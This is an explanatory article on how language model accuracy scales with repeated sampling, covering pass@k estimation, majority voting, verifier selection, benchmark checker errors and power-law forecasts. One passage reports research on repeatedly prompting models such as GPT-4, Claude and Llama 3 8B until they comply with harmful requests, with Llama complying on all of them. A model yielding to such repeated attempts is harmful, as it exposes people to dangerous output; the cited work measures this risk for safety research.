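# Pass@k, majority voting and verifier-guided search: how language model accuracy changes with the number of samples

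## The methods and how they are scored

Repeated sampling means running a language model several times on the same problem. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ, and it may solve a problem on one attempt after failing on another. There are four common ways to use the extra attempts. Pass@k counts a success if any of k attempts is right. Majority voting, or self-consistency, returns the most common answer. Best-of-N returns the answer that a verifier (anything that judges answers) scores highest. Verifier-guided search uses the verifier while the model is still writing, to decide which unfinished attempts to continue. Whether accuracy keeps rising with more attempts depends on the method, the task, the model and the verifier.

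The four methods took shape between 2019 and 2022. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a study of turning pseudocode into C++ programs, reported the share of programs its system got right within a fixed budget of trials. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) built on that score and gave pass@k its present form. It reported that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier on grade-school arithmetic, had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one the verifier scored highest. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) chose the most common answer instead of using a verifier. With 40 samples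 per question, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, the word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had released. The models have since been superseded, but the methods and scores are still in daily use. Later work found limits to the gains, including that accuracy from voting levels off as the number of samples grows.

### Why the answers differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different draw early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer.

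A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides each score by T before converting the scores to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. Two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1 would have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model picks the most likely token every time and gives essentially the same answer on every run, so repeated sampling is pointless.

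The best temperature depends on the number of samples. For a small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues got the best results at T = 0.2 with one sample and at T = 0.8 with a hundred, because variety matters more than the quality of each sample when there are many. Cobbe and colleagues used T = 0 for one sample and T = 0.7 for a hundred. A curve of accuracy against number of samples can look steeper or flatter depending on whether the researchers tuned the temperature at each point or held it fixed.

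For a fixed model, prompt and temperature, each problem has a success rate p, the probability that one sample is correct. Success rates vary widely within a single test. Chen and colleagues show three of their Python problems, on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The first asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list, the second for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions, and the third for a function that undoes a simple cipher. If samples are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k on one problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score for a test is the average pass@k over its problems.

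| Problem | p (one attempt) | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sum odd numbers in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Undo the cipher | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Putting the mean success rate, 0.358, into the formula would predict a pass@10 of 0.988, far above the true 0.631, because this treats the cipher problem as if it were of middling difficulty. At large k, a small increase in p matters more on hard problems than on easy ones. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, calculate that a small change in p changes a problem's pass@k by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. Raising p on the cipher problem from 0.005 to 0.006 raises its pass@100 by almost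 six percentage points, while the same increase on the easiest problem has no measurable effect.

### One pool of answers

In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The task is to find how many cookies each person gets. There are 96 cookies, so the answer is 6. Suppose a model attempts the problem eight times, and a verifier gives each finished solution a score between 0 and 1. The samples and scores here are invented.

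| Sample | Final answer | What the solution did | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | took a batch to be one dozen | 0.55 |
| 2 | 6 | correct | 0.81 |
| 3 | 96 | forgot to divide by 16 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 3 | took a batch to be one dozen | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1.5 | counted only one batch | 0.20 |
| 6 | 6 | correct | 0.67 |
| 7 | 3 | took a batch to be one dozen | 0.74 |
| 8 | 5 | slipped in the last division | 0.33 |

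Pass@8 counts this problem as solved, because samples 2 and 6 are right. Nothing in the score requires anyone to find them.

Majority voting ignores the reasoning and compares only the final answers. Here 3 gets three of the eight votes, 6 gets two and the other answers get one each, so the vote returns 3, which is wrong. The winner needs only more votes than any other answer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers scatter. If the three solutions that misread the batch size had each given a different wrong answer, 6 would have won with two votes. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It is poorly suited to programs and proofs, because two correct ones will almost never match word for word.

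Best-of-N, with N = 8, returns sample 2, which has the highest score and is correct. It would have returned a wrong answer if the verifier had given sample 7 a score of 0.85 instead of 0.74. Because best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring sample, it can return a wrong answer if the verifier scores one wrong answer too high, however well it judges the other seven samples. The verifier is usually a reward model, which learns from examples to give a finished answer a numerical score, but it can also be a language model prompted to check the work.

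Verifier-guided search scores solutions while they are being written, so it would have produced a different pool. The model first writes only the opening step of each solution. Samples 2, 3, 6 and 8 start correctly, with 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, and the other four start with an error. An accurate verifier drops those four, and the model writes two continuations of each remaining sample, which brings the number back to eight. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A verifier that misjudges the first step discards correct beginnings, and later steps cannot recover them. The search needs scores for unfinished solutions, which a process reward model supplies because it learns to score each step. In principle, the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues could also supply them, since it produced a score after every token. Kulal and colleagues used a compiler in a similar way in 2019. When a program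 failed to compile, their system looked for the shortest opening section that already caused the error, then excluded every other program with the same opening.

These methods involve two abilities, coverage and selection. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Selection is choosing one answer to return from many samples without knowing which is right. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Large Language Monkeys*, but call selection "precision". On the cookie problem, at least one sample is correct, but voting selects a wrong answer while best-of-N selects the right one. If no sample is correct, neither method can return a right answer, so coverage limits the accuracy of both.

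Chen and colleagues' results show how far below that ceiling a system ends up. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the Python problems with one sample. With a hundred samples, and the test suite to pick out a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%. Selecting by log-probability therefore achieved about a sixth of the possible gain over a single sample. Wang and colleagues weighted the votes on GSM8K by the model's probabilities and got 74.1%, against 74.4% for a plain count. The model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

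Selecting a correct sample is easy for some tasks because they have an exact checker, such as the software that checks formal mathematical proofs. An exact checker never accepts a wrong answer, so a system can return the first sample that passes, and its accuracy equals its coverage. A program's test suite can also be used to check samples, but it may accept wrong answers, which are called false positives.

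The methods also differ in how much computation they use. Voting needs only the samples, whereas a large verifier may use as much computation to score a solution as the model used to generate it. A compute-matched comparison gives each method the same total computation, including any used by the verifier. Kulal and colleagues already did something similar by counting each extra compiler call used to find a program's faulty opening as one of the system's 100 trials.

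### Estimating pass@k

In practice nobody knows p. An experimenter who wants pass@4 for the cookie problem has only a count: of n = 8 samples, c = 2 are correct. The simplest procedure is to draw four samples and record a one if any is right and a zero otherwise. This gives the correct result on average, but for a single problem it is extremely noisy. Chen and colleagues draw more samples than k (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100) and calculate the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one correct sample:

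pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Eight samples contain C(8, 4) = 70 groups of four. Six of the samples are wrong, so C(6, 4) = 15 of those groups contain only wrong samples. The estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.786.

A shortcut is to estimate p as c/n and put that into the formula for a known success rate. This gives 1 − (1 − 2/8)^4 = 0.684, about 0.1 lower than the first calculation. The results differ because the first calculation draws samples without replacement. Each wrong sample drawn leaves fewer wrong ones behind, so the chance of four failures is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 = 0.214. The shortcut in effect draws with replacement, so it can count the same wrong sample as more than one attempt, and its chance of four failures is (6/8)^4 = 0.316. At k = 8, the shortcut gives 0.90, but the result should be 1 because the eight samples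 include correct ones.

The group-counting formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated experiments equals the true pass@k, even though it draws on a limited number of wrong answers and the model can always produce more. The shortcut's average is too low. It treats 2/8 as the exact value of p when it is only an estimate, and an underestimate of p raises the shortcut's failure probability by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. Suppose p is 0.25, so that the true pass@4 is 0.684, and someone repeats the eight-sample experiment many times. The shortcut's results average 0.607, while the formula's average 0.684. The formula can still miss on any one run. When two of the eight samples are correct, it gives 0.786, while the shortcut gives exactly 0.684. The formula is unbiased because any particular group of k independent samples is all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k,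 so the expected share of all-wrong groups is also (1 − p)^k.

The formula gives an estimate of zero when none of the n samples is correct, even if p is small but not zero. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand yields no correct answer in 200 samples about 82% of the time. The formula also assumes that the order of the attempts makes no difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that for agents, which are models that act on files, websites or databases, this holds only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. For example, an agent that cancels an order on its first attempt faces a different task on its second.

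### Why pass@k cannot fall

Pass@k never falls as k grows, because another sample cannot remove a correct answer already drawn. This property is called monotone scaling, and pass@k has it by definition for any model and any task. Pass@k rises with k whenever p lies strictly between zero and one. For the pool of eight, the estimates for one, two, four and eight attempts are 0.25, 0.46, 0.79 and 1. Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%, so a rising curve alone is not evidence of skill. A model's skill has to be judged by how fast its curve rises and how that curve compares with those of other models or random guessing.

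A rise in pass@k does not guarantee better accuracy for a system that must return one answer. Suppose the eight cookie samples reflect the model's true answer frequencies, so that it gives the wrong answer, 3, in 37.5% of attempts and the right answer, 6, in 25%. With a thousand votes, 3 almost always wins, so accuracy on this problem falls from 25% with a single sample to nearly zero, while pass@1000 is nearly one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists steady improvement with the number of samples as a property of majority voting. That is a fair description of problems where the right answer is also the model's most common one, but on the cookie problem more votes make accuracy worse. Best-of-N is not guaranteed to improve either, since every extra sample is another chance for the verifier to overrate a mistake.

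### When every attempt must be right

One success in eight tries is a poor record for a customer-service agent. For such work, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed, rather than at least one. For one problem it equals p^k, and the unbiased estimate from n samples is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k samples in which every sample is correct. Pass^k equals pass@k at k = 1, but the two diverge as k grows because pass^k can only fall or stay level, while pass@k can only rise or stay level. On the cookie problem, pass^k drops from 0.25 for one attempt to 0.036 for two, and to zero from three onwards because only two samples are correct.

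Yao and colleagues tested agents that handled returns, exchanges and cancellations for a simulated shop customer. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but the chance that it would complete the same task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. If every task had a 61% success rate, the chance of eight successes would have been about 2%. The much higher result means that the agent could do some of the tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

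Current models are far more dependable, yet the same gap shows up on very easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark that Google researchers published in November 2026, put 544 prompts to 18 models. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants, and people who tried one prompt from each family answered 90.8% correctly, typically in about a minute. Each model answered every prompt six times. The results for the five best models, all from OpenAI and Google, depend a good deal on what counts as success:

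| What has to be right | Average of the five | Range |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of four runs on a prompt | 97.8% | 97.0–98.4% |
| A single run | 96.9% | 95.6–97.8% |
| All four runs on a prompt | 95.5% | 93.8–97.5% |
| All 16 runs, four on each prompt in a family | 85.8% | 80.5–92.4% |

The last row is the paper's main measure, and it is strict. If a model gets one prompt right in five runs out of six, that prompt's chance of four successes in four runs is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4), or one third. The whole family then scores one third, even if the model gets the other three prompts right every time. For these five models, requiring four successes in a row instead of one lowers the score by only about 1.4 percentage points. Most of the drop to 86% comes from requiring success on four different prompts at once.

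The errors are also concentrated on a minority of prompts. If sixteen runs were independent and each had a 96.9% chance of success, all sixteen would succeed only about 60% of the time, and the measured figure is much higher because of this concentration. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to prompts that a model got wrong in all six runs and half to prompts on which its answers varied. Extra samples could help only with the second group. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong at least once, so the percentages do not describe easy questions in general.

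## Ten thousand attempts per problem: how coverage grows

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues measured how coverage changes when a model makes thousands of attempts at each problem. DeepMind's AlphaCode had already drawn up to a million samples per problem, but only for programming contests. Brown and colleagues applied a single procedure to mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with models of very different sizes. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but researchers studying repeated sampling have often built on their results or disputed them.

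The title refers to the theorem that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random forever will eventually type any given text. By the same reasoning, a model that gives every possible answer some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited samples. The practical question is how much coverage it can reach with a feasible number of samples.

### The experiment

| Task | What the model has to do | Problems | Samples per problem | What counts as correct |
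|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | solve grade-school word problems | 128 | 10,000 | final answer matches the key |
| MATH | solve harder mathematics problems | 128 | 10,000 | final answer matches the key |
| MiniF2F-MATH | write formal proofs in the language Lean | 130 | 10,000 | the Lean proof checker accepts |
| CodeContests | write programs for contest problems | 140 | 10,000 | the program passes hidden tests |
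| SWE-bench Lite | fix reported bugs in real software | 300 | 250 | the repository's tests pass |

On the first four tasks, the researchers used two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each problem, they drew independent samples from the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.5 for proofs and 0.6 for the rest. SWE-bench Lite involves texts too long for Llama 3, so they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct with software that let it search and edit a code repository. Each attempt was a whole session of searching and editing, and the researchers stopped at 250 attempts per problem to limit the cost.

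They then tested a wider set of 13 models on MATH and CodeContests, ranging in size from Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, to the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

### How far coverage rose

| Model | Task | One sample | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% |

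The SWE-bench Lite result attracted the most attention. The best system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% of the issues with one attempt. DeepSeek's model was much weaker on a single attempt but covered 56% with 250. The Llama models also began below GPT-4o's single-attempt score on every task and ended above it. Growth was often close to log-linear, so each doubling of the number of samples added a similar amount of coverage, averaging about five percentage points on SWE-bench Lite.

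The exception is Pythia on CodeContests. Eight Pythia models each generated 10,000 programs for each of 140 problems, and none of the 11.2 million programs passed. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

The same family did surprisingly well on MATH, but some of that success may be luck. Grading was based only on the final answer, and many answers in MATH are small whole numbers. With 10,000 attempts, a success rate of 7 in 100,000 per attempt gives an even chance of at least one correct answer, so a model that writes plausible numbers without solving the problems could still cover many of them. A program is far less likely to pass a set of tests by accident.

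### Why curves from one family look alike

Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of samples on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances multiply the number of samples by the same factor. The curves for models from the same family were S-shaped with similar slopes, but some were further to the left than others. When the researchers shifted the curves sideways to pass through a common point, the curves largely overlapped.

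This can happen because pass@k depends almost entirely on p multiplied by k when p is small. The success rate of 0.005 on the cipher problem gave a 39% chance of solving it in 100 attempts, and a rate of 0.05 would give a 40% chance in 10. If a larger model is ten times as likely as a smaller one to succeed on each hard problem, it needs a tenth as many samples to reach any given level of coverage. On a logarithmic axis, dividing every k by ten shifts the curve left without changing its shape. The shape depends on how success rates are spread across the problems.

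The paper also fits each curve with the formula c = exp(a·k^b), where c is coverage and a and b are negative. A sideways shift of the curve changes a but not b. On CodeContests, b is −0.11 for both the 8B and the 70B Llama, while a is −3.88 for the smaller model and −2.52 for the larger one. The exponent b varies more for Pythia on MATH, from −0.18 for the smallest model to −0.35 for the largest. The bigger Pythia models therefore gain more from each extra sample than a pure shift would predict.

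### Many attempts by a small model or one by a large model

The size of the shift largely determines which model needs less compute to reach a given coverage. The 70B Llama needs roughly nine times as much arithmetic per token as the 8B model, so the smaller model uses less compute if it can match the larger one with fewer than about nine times as many samples. The numbers below are derived from the fitted curves.

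| Task | 8B samples needed to match one 70B sample | Higher coverage at equal computation |
|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F-MATH | about 1 | 8B |
| MATH | about 4 | 8B |
| GSM8K | about 5 | 8B |
| CodeContests | about 50 | 70B, at almost every budget |

The last column comes from a direct comparison by Brown and colleagues and is consistent with the estimates. The curve fits the MiniF2F data poorly, but the two models already had similar success rates on that benchmark.

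The researchers also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite in 2024, giving every model the same software for editing code.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five attempts by the cheap model solved more issues than one attempt by either expensive model, for less than a third of the money. At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts would cost about $1.80 per issue, roughly ten times as much as one attempt by Claude, and would solve about twice as many issues. These comparisons favor repeated sampling because they count an issue as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests. A developer fixing a new bug usually has no such tests and would have to choose among the five patches.

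Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Kinetics* that counting only arithmetic can also understate the resources small models use. To write each new token, a model has to reread stored data about all the earlier ones, and in long answers this takes more time than the arithmetic. Small models store a lot of this data for their size. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs another 3.5 for a text of 32,000 tokens, while the 32B model needs only 8 gigabytes for the same text. When Sadhukhan and colleagues also counted memory access, moving to a larger Qwen3 model was a better use of resources than drawing more samples, up to a size of about 14 billion parameters. Beyond that, drawing more samples was better. This correction matters most for models that reason at length. It probably affects the original comparison less, because the Llama solutions to GSM8K and MATH were limited to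 512 tokens.

More recently, Song and Zheng (2026) tested several sizes of Qwen3.5 in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*. They drew 2,048 samples for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, a US school mathematics competition, and 512 for each of 175 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They prompted the models to answer without a separate thinking stage.

| Model | AIME, one sample | AIME, 2,048 samples | LiveCodeBench, one sample | LiveCodeBench, 512 samples |
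|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 12.2% | 73.3% | 14.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.2% | 90.0% | 34.5% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.4% | 93.3% | 51.2% | 84.0% |

The AIME results at 2,048 samples are weak evidence of skill, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 2,048 random guesses would include the right one about 87% of the time. The programming results are more informative. On those problems, the 2B model covers fewer with 512 attempts than the 35B model solves with one. The case for small models is also weakened by the fact that the 35B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. It therefore needs no more arithmetic per token than the 4B model, although it takes up far more memory, and it does better than the 4B model in every column.

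Larger models do not always have higher coverage. On a third test, Minerva's 272 quantitative problems, the 2B model covered 90% with 2,048 samples and the 35B model covered 79%, even though the larger model was more accurate on a single attempt. Song and Zheng graded some of their Minerva runs differently, which may explain part of the gap.

### Newer models have less to gain on familiar tests

Stronger models solve more problems on nearly every attempt, which leaves fewer that extra samples could help solve. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) compared two reasoning models with an older 70B model on 500 problems, with 30 samples each. The older model averaged 76.2% and gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 195 problems. The reasoning models both averaged 96.1% and gave mixed answers on only 65 and 63 problems.

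On software tasks, coverage can now level off after a handful of attempts. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, 500 issues that people had checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. It solved 67.0% with one attempt and covered 79.0% with eight. Doubling the attempts to 16 added 0.2 percentage points, or one issue. Coverage for DeepSeek's older model was still rising at 250 attempts, though on a different selection of issues.

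Coverage has more room to grow on harder problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system from 2025, on a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 27% with one run to 34% with two, 40% with four, 45% with eight and 49% with 16. Each doubling added about one percentage point less than the one before, so growth was slower than log-linear. Using a simple extrapolation, Epoch AI expected further runs to add only about six points.

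A model given many attempts can match a stronger model's single attempt. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the hardest group of problems. The standard GPT-5.4 matched that score with ten attempts. Newer models have since scored higher than both.

### Mistakes in the checkers

Coverage figures depend on the tests used to check whether samples are correct. Brown and colleagues found that 34 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, or 11.3%, had unstable tests, which could pass a solution on one run and fail it on the next. For 30 of those problems, the benchmark's own solution sometimes failed. Two problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. Some of the model's patches did not fix the order of the items, so they passed only when the items happened to come out in the order the tests required.

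The researchers ran each unstable test suite 11 times and used the majority result. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them when there are many attempts. If a faulty patch passed one run in five, it would win a majority of 11 runs only about 1% of the time, but if all 250 attempts had the same fault, the chance that at least one was accepted would be about 95%. A better safeguard is to leave out the problems with unstable tests. Without them, coverage with 250 attempts was 54.1% instead of 56%, and the best single-attempt system scored 41.4% instead of 43%, so the main result barely changed.

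CodeContests had the opposite fault, because its tests could reject correct programs. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem rules out, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. Of the 122 problems that came with correct Python solutions, 35 had at least one correct solution that failed the tests. On such problems, a correct program passes only if it also happens to produce the output the tests expect. Extra attempts make this more likely, so part of the rise in coverage on CodeContests may come from matching the tests' quirks.

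### Finding the correct answer in the pool

GSM8K and MATH have answer keys for grading but no checker that a user could run on a new problem. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer: majority voting, best-of-N with a reward model, and majority voting weighted by reward score. All three stopped improving at around 100 samples.

The gap was widest for the 8B Llama on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. The 10,000 samples included a correct answer to 126 of the 128 problems, but this method picked a correct one for only 53.

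Majority voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, as on the cookie problem. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that extra votes then only make the wrong choice more likely. A reward model could in principle recognize a rare correct solution, provided that the solution's reasoning supports its answer. If the model had reached the right number through invalid reasoning, checking the solution would be as hard as solving the problem.

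To find out, the researchers read 105 of the 8B model's GSM8K solutions whose final answers matched the key.

| Share of samples matching the key | Solutions read | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The three solutions missing from the first row belong to a problem whose answer key is wrong. The correct answer, a father's average loss over three horse races, is $3.50, but the key lists $3. The 70B model never produced $3 in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem it failed to cover.

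The reasoning was usually sound even when correct answers were rare, so there were sound solutions for a better verifier to find. The evidence for the hardest problems is limited, however. The first row covers only five problems, including the faulty one, and all are at grade-school level. The check also doesn't show how Pythia-160M arrived at its correct answers on MATH.

Later selection methods have recovered much more of the gap, at least for software. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that several of the same researchers built for SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten candidate patches for each issue and a test for each patch. The system ran every test on every patch and kept the three patches that passed the most tests. The model then wrote further tests to tell those three apart and chose one. Picking a patch at random would have solved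 45.8% of the issues, and coverage was 69.8%. The system solved 57.4%, so selection recovered about half of the possible gain.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues' system asked models to reject bad patches and then compare the remaining ones in pairs. With GPT-5.4 nano, a single attempt solved 67.0% of the issues, and coverage with eight attempts was 79.0%. The system solved 76.4%, recovering 78% of the gap between the two. For 89% of the issues it still missed, none of the eight patches was correct, so better selection could not have helped.

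Coverage can grow without making the selected answers more accurate. On a set of hard geometry problems, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found that going from 8 to 16 samples raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of a trained selector stayed at about 38%. Models with equal coverage can also differ greatly in how easy their correct answers are to find. Song and Zheng removed three quarters of the expert modules (components that the model switches on selectively) from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The original and reduced models both covered 29 of the 30 AIME problems with 2,048 samples, but majority voting got 90.0% right with the original and 66.7% with the reduced model.

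Selection also improves when the verifier has more information. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested a selector on a fixed set of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B. The set had a coverage of 79.2%. The selector solved 67.0% of the issues without access to the code repository and 69.6% with it, which raised the share of the possible gain it recovered from 24% to 40%.

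## Predicting pass@k beyond the samples drawn

The group-counting formula works only when k is no larger than n, the number of samples per problem. Measuring pass@10,000 directly therefore takes at least 10,000 samples per problem, which few developers can afford for large models and long tasks. The figure still matters to them, partly because a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts will do so regularly if millions of people use it. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate pass@k at large k from a small number of samples.

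### Why the failure rate falls slowly

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. With p = 0.1, it is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100.

Whole benchmarks improve much more slowly. The law that Brown and colleagues fitted to their coverage curves, written with a positive b, is

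coverage = exp(a·k^(−b)), where a is negative.

When coverage is close to one, the failure rate under this law is approximately −a·k^(−b). This is a power law, so the failure rate falls by a constant factor each time k doubles, rather than with each extra attempt as it would under exponential decay.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, set out to reconcile the two patterns. They plotted the Pythia models' results on each of 128 MATH problems separately. Each problem's curve fell exponentially, while the average curve followed a power law. They found the same contrast in records of repeated attempts to make models such as GPT-4 and Claude comply with 159 harmful requests.

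The spread of success rates across problems explains this. In k attempts, a model usually solves problems with p well above 1/k and usually fails on those with p well below it. The failure rate is therefore close to the share of problems with p below about 1/k. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 mostly adds solutions to problems with p between 0.001 and 0.01, so the gain depends on how many of those the benchmark contains. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the failure rate falls as k^(−b) for large k exactly when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1).

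The Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1, shows how this works. Its density is p^(α−1)·(1−p)^(β−1) / B(α, β), where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability one. A small α puts many problems close to p = 0. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives

failure rate = B(α, β+k) / B(α, β),

because the factor (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p) that is already in the density. In terms of the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, this equals Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+k) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+k)]. For large k, the ratio Γ(β+k)/Γ(α+β+k) approaches k^(−α), so the failure rate falls as k^(−α).

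Suppose α = 0.5 and β = 1. The share of problems with a success rate below x is then √x, so 10% of problems have p below 0.01 and 1% have p below 0.0001. The mean success rate is one third.

| Samples k | Actual failure rate | Failure rate if every problem had p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 40.6% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 21.7% | 0.15% |
| 64 | 11.0% | practically 0 |
| 256 | 5.5% | practically 0 |
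| 1,024 | 2.8% | practically 0 |

Beyond the first few rows, halving the failures takes four times as many samples. In general it takes 2^(1/α) times as many, which is 16 times for α = 0.25.

The last column uses the shortcut 1 − (1 − mean p)^k, which also overstated pass@10 for the three Python problems earlier. Bay and Yearick prove that the shortcut never underestimates pass@k. This is because (1 − p)^k is convex in p (its graph curves upward), so its average across problems is at least as large as its value at the mean p. The shortcut is exact only at k = 1 or when every problem has the same success rate.

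Some curves do not follow a power law. Llama 3 8B complied with all the harmful requests within the allowed attempts. With no group of very hard requests to slow the decline, its failure rate fell faster than any power law. If some problems have p = 0, coverage instead levels off below one, which the fitted law cannot describe because exp(a·k^(−b)) always approaches one as k grows.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws appear often because benchmark designers choose problems with a range of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to report a striking regularity than its absence. Neither reason guarantees that results on a new benchmark will follow a power law.

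### Fitting the success rates instead of the curve

The simplest forecast draws a straight line through the measured points on logarithmic axes and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give four objections to this:

- The points are not independent. All the estimates come from the same samples, and for a problem with both right and wrong answers, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others.
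- The points are not equally reliable. With 100 samples on a problem with p = 0.01, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.01 for pass@1 and 0.48 for pass@100. Ordinary regression gives both the same weight.
- The benchmark may not follow a power law.
- Even if it does, the law holds only at large k, and a small experiment covers only small k.

The Beta example illustrates the last objection. A line through its failure rates at one and four samples predicts a 5.6% failure rate at 1,024 samples, twice the true rate.

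The regression that Kazdan and colleagues tested fits a line to the logarithm of pass@k itself, and it often predicted success rates above 100%. Predictions from Brown and colleagues' formula cannot exceed 100%, because the exponential of a negative number is below one, but the four objections apply to it too.

Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed fitting the distribution of success rates and calculating pass@k from it. Their method sorted each problem's measured success rate into bins and chose the distribution that best matched the bins. On simulated data, it estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of regression. Kazdan and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same researchers, found that the binning gave too much weight to very low success rates, so the method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

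Their replacement works directly with the counts. It assumes that each problem's p comes from a Beta distribution and that the number of correct samples then follows the binomial distribution, as it does for repeated tosses of a biased coin. Together these give the probability of s correct samples out of n:

C(n, s) · B(s+α, n−s+β) / B(α, β).

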